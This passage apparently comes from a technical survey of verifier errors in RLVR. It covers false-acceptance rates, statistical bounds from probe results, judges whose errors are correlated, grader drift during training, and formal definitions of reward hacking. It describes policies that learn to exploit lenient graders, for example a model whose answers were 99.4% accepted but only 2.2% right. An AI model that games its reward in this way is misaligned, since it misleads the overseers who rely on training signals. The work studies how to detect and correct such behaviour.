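The formula for *J* treats all wrong completions alike. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, instead divide completions into right ones, wrong ones that the grader accepts, and rejected ones. To keep the analysis simple, they assume that the grader never rejects a right completion. If *p* is the share of completions accepted and *q* is the share of those that are wrong, then

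true success rate = *p* × (1 − *q*)

Reward depends only on the acceptance rate *p*, so it can rise while the true success rate falls. Suppose training raises acceptance from 40% to 60%, while the share of accepted completions that are wrong rises from 30% to 60%. Reward rises by 20 points, but the true success rate falls from 28% to 24%.

In the analysis, two pressures determine whether *q* grows. The first comes from the accepted errors already present, which contribute to the reward signal in proportion to their share. The larger that share, the more strongly training favours further accepted errors, so in theory their initial frequency matters.

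The second pressure depends on what right completions and accepted errors have in common. Learning to prefer right completions to rejected ones can also make accepted errors more likely, sometimes by a larger factor than right completions. It can also make accepted errors less likely, and if that effect is strong enough, *q* falls. On this theory, the flat share in the MBPP experiment means the two pressures roughly cancelled out, although nobody has measured them there.

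In the simulations, the outcome depended on what share of accepted completions were wrong at the start. At 10%, true success improved. At 30%, it improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout. These figures are not general thresholds, because the second pressure varies by task.

They also trained a small language model to replace digits according to a rule. The grader checked only the last two digits, and the prompt contained a misleading hint that was correct only in those two. The team had first taught the model to produce right answers and wrong answers that the grader would accept, in equal proportion. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on new prompts, but only 2.2% were right. The set-up made the error unusually easy to find, so the result shows that this can happen but doesn't indicate how often.

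The theory also explains why nobody could have detected the MBPP problem from the training rewards alone. Two cases can have identical prompts, completions and rewards even if every accepted completion is right in one and some are wrong in the other. Training proceeds identically in both, so nobody can tell them apart from the training records. Moya and colleagues prove that this holds even with a complete record of the policy's parameters. The MBPP experiment revealed the false rewards only because it included a second test suite and a careful review of the disagreements.

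### Adding correct grades during training

Correct verdicts on some of the completions can reverse the damage. Moya and colleagues checked a random sample of the accepted answers in the digit task and adjusted each update to make the known errors less likely without slowing the growth in acceptance. In the end, 97.2% of answers were right when they checked every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they checked a quarter of them.

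Egashira and colleagues tried a simpler method, replacing the faulty grader with the exact one at regular intervals. When they used the exact grader in one step out of ten, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were mostly just delayed. To prevent the "python" collapse, they had to use it in every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept writing the trigger while also learning to solve the problem. The faulty grader accepted everything, so nearly all the useful signal came from the exact grader's steps.

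## What a probe result can and cannot prove

Egashira and colleagues could track the policy's true success rate only because a program can grade decimal sums perfectly. Most tasks have no such program, so a team must decide from a limited set of probe results whether a grader is good enough to train on.

A grader has a fault if it accepts even one completion that a tester has confirmed to be wrong, or rejects one confirmed to be right, however well it does on other probes. One such error does not show how common the fault is, and the finding depends on the tester's confirmation, since several of the "attacks" in the coding audits turned out to be real fixes. If the grader makes no errors in a run, that only puts an upper limit on its error rate for similar probes.

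### How much a clean run rules out

Suppose a grader errs on a share *r* of some population of probes. If a tester draws *n* of them independently, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *r* gives

95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

| Probes without an error | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 61 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
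| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

The first row matches the automated red team that succeeded on none of 61 science tasks. If its true success rate had been above 4.8%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of failing on all 61. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 4.8%, because that probability also depends on how plausible high rates were before the test. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents, uses a two-sided version of this calculation, the Clopper–Pearson interval, which would put the upper limit at 5.9%. The interval's guarantee assumes that the trials are independent and all have the same chance of success.

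The bound can be too loose for hard tasks. In the first worked example, the policy solved 5% of its attempts, so keeping wrong work to 10% of rewarded attempts required a false-acceptance rate of about half a percent. Showing that a grader meets this standard would take about 600 near-misses, all correctly rejected.

The red team made one attempt per task, so the 4.8% upper bound applies to its success rate per attempt, not to the share of hackable tasks. If 28 of the 61 tasks were hackable and the attacker had a 10% chance of success on each, it would fail on all 28 about 5% of the time (0.9²⁸). A stronger attacker would have a different success rate on the same graders.

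Xin's audit of maths checkers shows that a bound on false acceptance can fail badly outside the range of inputs tested. The cascade correctly rejected 1,081 answers that were off by one from a small reference, which gives an upper bound of 0.28% on its false acceptance rate for such answers. But it accepted every off-by-one answer when the reference was at least 10,000.

Pooling different kinds of probe can also hide a much higher upper bound on the false acceptance rate for one kind, as it did in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*. The grader accepted three of 800 invalid outputs, which gives an upper bound of about 1%. But one of the three was among the 48 outputs that were not tables or other structured data, and for those 48 alone the bound is about 9.5%.

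### Flaws too rare for the probes

Suppose that one completion in 10,000 contains a flaw that the grader wrongly accepts. If a tester draws 1,000 probes from the same policy, the chance that at least one contains the flaw is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

If a flaw affects one in 10,000 completions, it would take about 30,000 probes to have a 95% chance of finding it at least once. A training run with a million completions would contain the flaw about 100 times, even if training did not make it more common.

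In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict rare events from small samples. They studied requests for dangerous information, which a model may refuse many times before it complies once. For each request, they estimated the probability *p* of a harmful answer, instead of recording only whether one answer was harmful. They converted each probability to a score, −log(−log *p*). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fitted this line to the ten highest scores and extended it to estimate the highest probability of a harmful answer in a much larger set of requests.

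Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 requests to estimate the risk among 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. In tests forecasting the risk from the single worst request, the method underestimated it 34% of the time.

A tester could do something similar with a grader by estimating, for each task, how often the policy produces a wrong completion that the grader accepts. But the method assumes that the small and large sets come from the same distribution, and it evaluates a fixed model.

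### Probes that share an author or a model

A thousand probes from one template may reveal little more than ten, because a grader that handles one correctly will probably handle the rest correctly too. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size. For *N* probes in groups of *m*, where results within a group have a correlation of *ρ*,

effective number of probes ≈ *N* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

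Ray's strict tool-call grader rejected all 500 wrong calls in a sample. If the calls were independent, the upper bound on its false acceptance rate would be 0.6%. But they came from only eight kinds of alteration, with about 62 calls per kind. With a correlation of 0.2 within each kind, the 500 calls provide as much information as about 38 independent calls, and the bound rises to about 8%. If the grader gives the same verdict on every call of one kind, they provide only as much information as eight, and the bound is 31%. Even that bound is optimistic, because Ray did not choose the eight kinds at random.

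Labels have the same problem when they come from several language models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied the formula to judges that choose the better of two responses. The main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, so the panel carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

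More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as those from one company. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two groups tended to fail on different pairs. However, the mixed panel's vote was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges alone.

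*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result on a different task. All nine judges were wrong on the same 5.1% of items, about 51 cases. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. A tester who used unanimous verdicts as labels would have mislabeled all of those cases.

The model-reviewed audits depend on verdicts that may be wrong. Rajan's count of 60 wrong fixes in the first pass over the SWE-smith training data came from one Claude model. A second Claude model agreed on 56 of these and judged another 32 patches wrong, bringing the total judged wrong by at least one model to 92. The range of 56 to 92 reflects disagreement between the two models, but it does not account for errors that both made.

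### Training changes the sample

Statistical bounds assume that future completions come from the same distribution as the probes. Training breaks this assumption because it makes whatever the grader rewards more common. A grader's false-acceptance rate is an average over the wrong completions that a particular policy writes, so it can change even if the grader's code stays the same.

In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the grader that accepted answers within 10% of the right value had a false-acceptance rate of nearly 100% by about step 50. Even an accurate estimate of that rate made before training would have been out of date after roughly 13,000 completions.

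*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of graders for robots, predicts the same effect in robotics but notes that nobody has measured it there yet.

A grader can also become less reliable even if the policy exploits no particular flaw, because a better model's mistakes are harder to spot. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve maths, knowledge and reasoning problems, then had each model judge the solutions of all 15 without seeing the reference answers. To make the comparison fair, they measured the share of wrong solutions each judge rejected (the true-negative rate) only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once.

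On maths, Qwen2.5-72B's false-acceptance rate was 32% for solutions written by Llama 3.1 8B and 83% for those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The pattern was similar in all three subjects and for nearly all the judges. Their acceptance rate for correct solutions was already high and rose slightly with stronger solvers.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in the mistakes that weak and strong models make. Weak models contradict themselves or make other errors on the surface of the text. Strong models more often make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. The researchers used a separate language model to check the solutions and found that surface errors were less common in those from stronger models.

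If a judge with these rates never rejected right solutions, its Youden's index *J* would fall from 0.68 to 0.17, so the learning signal would weaken as the policy improved. But the study compared different models and did not follow one policy through training. Gupta and Joshi regard such drift as only a hypothesis for graders that have a reference answer. Having the reference answer makes a consistent but wrong solution much easier to reject. Labelling errors may also exaggerate the drop. If an answer key is wrong on a few problems, it can mark right answers as wrong. These answers make up a larger share of a strong model's apparent mistakes than of a weak model's, and a judge would be correct to accept them.

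### When one reward function can be hacked relative to another

A tester might hope to prove that a grader is close enough to the true goal for training to be safe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show how demanding such a guarantee would be. They compare a true reward function with a proxy, the reward that training actually uses. The two are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies A and B such that

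- the proxy gives A a higher expected reward than B, and
- the true reward function gives A a lower expected reward than B.

If no such pair exists, the two functions are unhackable, and raising the proxy reward can never lower the true one.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room, but the proxy rewards only the attic.

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
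|---|---|---|
| A: clean the attic | 1 | 1 |
| B: clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 |

The proxy scores A higher although B is better, so the proxy and the true reward form a hackable pair. If the proxy also rewards the bedroom, it never reverses the true ranking of two policies that make a fixed choice about each room. Reversals become possible again once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic 60% of the time, and no other room, has a proxy reward of 0.6 and a true reward of 0.6. One that cleans the attic half the time and always cleans the kitchen has a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 1.5.

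Their main theorem generalises this to environments with finitely many states and actions, where the reward depends only on the current state and action. The set of policies must contain an open set, which roughly means a policy together with every policy whose probabilities differ from it by a small enough amount. Two reward functions can then be unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the set identically, or if one of them gives every policy the same expected reward. The set of all policies that can act at random contains an open set, and so does the set of nearly optimal policies.

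For a finite set of policies, however, every reward function has an unhackable proxy that neither ranks the policies in the same order nor scores them all equally, as long as at least two of the policies behave differently. A team choosing among ten saved versions of a model could therefore check whether the grader ever scores a worse version above a better one, but the result would cover only those ten.

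A language model resembles the first case because training adjusts its probabilities in small steps, although a network may not be able to reach every nearby set of probabilities. Even if it cannot, a single lenient error is enough to create a hackable pair. If a grader accepts one wrong answer to a question, a policy that always writes that answer gets a reward of 1, while a policy that solves the question 90% of the time and otherwise fails gets 0.9. Probes cannot rule out such an answer unless they cover every possible completion.

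The theorem does not imply that training will find the answer. Skalse and colleagues write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking" and call their own definition arguably too strict. It does not account for how likely training is to reach the two policies or how much worse the favoured one is. It also counts a proxy as hackable if the proxy undervalues excellent behaviour that training would be unlikely to discover. The MBPP test suite was hackable by this standard, yet the policies trained on it did about as well as the others. A team therefore cannot use the definition to decide which of two imperfect graders is safer.

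Moya and colleagues connect the definition to what happens during training. They prove that training passes through a hackable pair exactly when, at some moment, the acceptance rate *p* and the wrong share *q* of accepted completions satisfy

*p* × (growth rate of *q*) > (1 − *q*) × (growth rate of *p*)

The left side is the success lost when a larger share of accepted completions is wrong, and the right side is the success gained from accepting more completions.

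Laidlaw and colleagues later proposed a definition that compares only two policies, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as less strict. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, such as the model before training. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy does. Probes drawn from the reference policy can test the correlation, but they provide little evidence about the policy that maximises the proxy.

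### Errors in the reference and in the task

Statistical bounds also assume that the labels are right. If an answer key gives 12 where the right answer is 15, a tester who builds probes from the key will label 12 as right and 15 as wrong, and a grader that uses the same key will agree. The probes will show no error, although the grader accepts a wrong answer and rejects the right one. Adding more probes from the same key only makes the estimate of agreement with the key more precise.

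A second reference can reveal the conflict, but someone has to read the task to decide which side is wrong. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, a study of MBPP, describes the shortcut of assuming that a task's extra tests are broken if policies from both training groups fail all of them. This shortcut is unreliable because policies from five training runs can share the same wrong convention and fail every test for that reason.

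The reference can also be right but too specific. Rajan examined training data from R2E-Gym, where the references are real changes to software projects, and found that 59% of the patches differed from the reference only on inputs that the issue did not describe. Many such patches may be valid, but comparing them with the reference cannot show which ones are.

Even perfect labels cannot show whether the stated task was the right one. Skalse and colleagues conclude from their theorem that if a designer has broad aims but rewards only a narrow task, the reward will be hackable relative to those aims, even if the grader measures the task perfectly. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy itself before deployment.

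### Probing the policy's own completions during training

The strongest reply to these objections is that a team can keep drawing random samples of the policy's completions and checking them independently, instead of relying on probes written before training. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own completions at the start and end of training.

This largely solves the sampling problem, because the probes come from the distribution that currently matters. It also makes rare flaws less worrying, because a flaw that stays at one in 10,000 completions contributes little to training, and one that training reinforces becomes easier to find. Once a flaw accounts for 5% of accepted completions, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including it, compared with the 30,000 probes needed at the start. The digit experiment by Moya and colleagues supports this approach,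 since checking a quarter of the accepted answers was enough to reverse the damage.

The checks have to be frequent. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, a team checking every 100 steps could have missed the whole rise in false acceptances. The checks also need to include rejected completions, or they will miss false rejections. The guarantee Moya and colleagues prove assumes that audits cover every accepted error the policy produces, and their experiment with partial coverage used a task with one simple shortcut.

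A test can also make a working checker appear to deteriorate as the policy improves. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) considers graders made of several parts, where a team tests one part by comparing its verdicts with success on the whole task. Suppose a completion needs both the right format and the right answer, and the format checker is perfect. Early in training, 80 of every 100 failed completions might have a bad format, so the checker catches 80. Once the policy has learned the format, only 5 in 100 might, so the checker catches 5. The team may then retrain or replace a working checker. Comparing its verdicts with labels for the format alone would avoid this mistake.

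Checks that use a faulty answer key will repeat its errors on every new completion, so sampling throughout training does not correct the reference. People who judge the completions without seeing the key or the written criteria can catch some of these errors, but even if they found none in 100 completions, the upper bound on the error rate would still be 3%.
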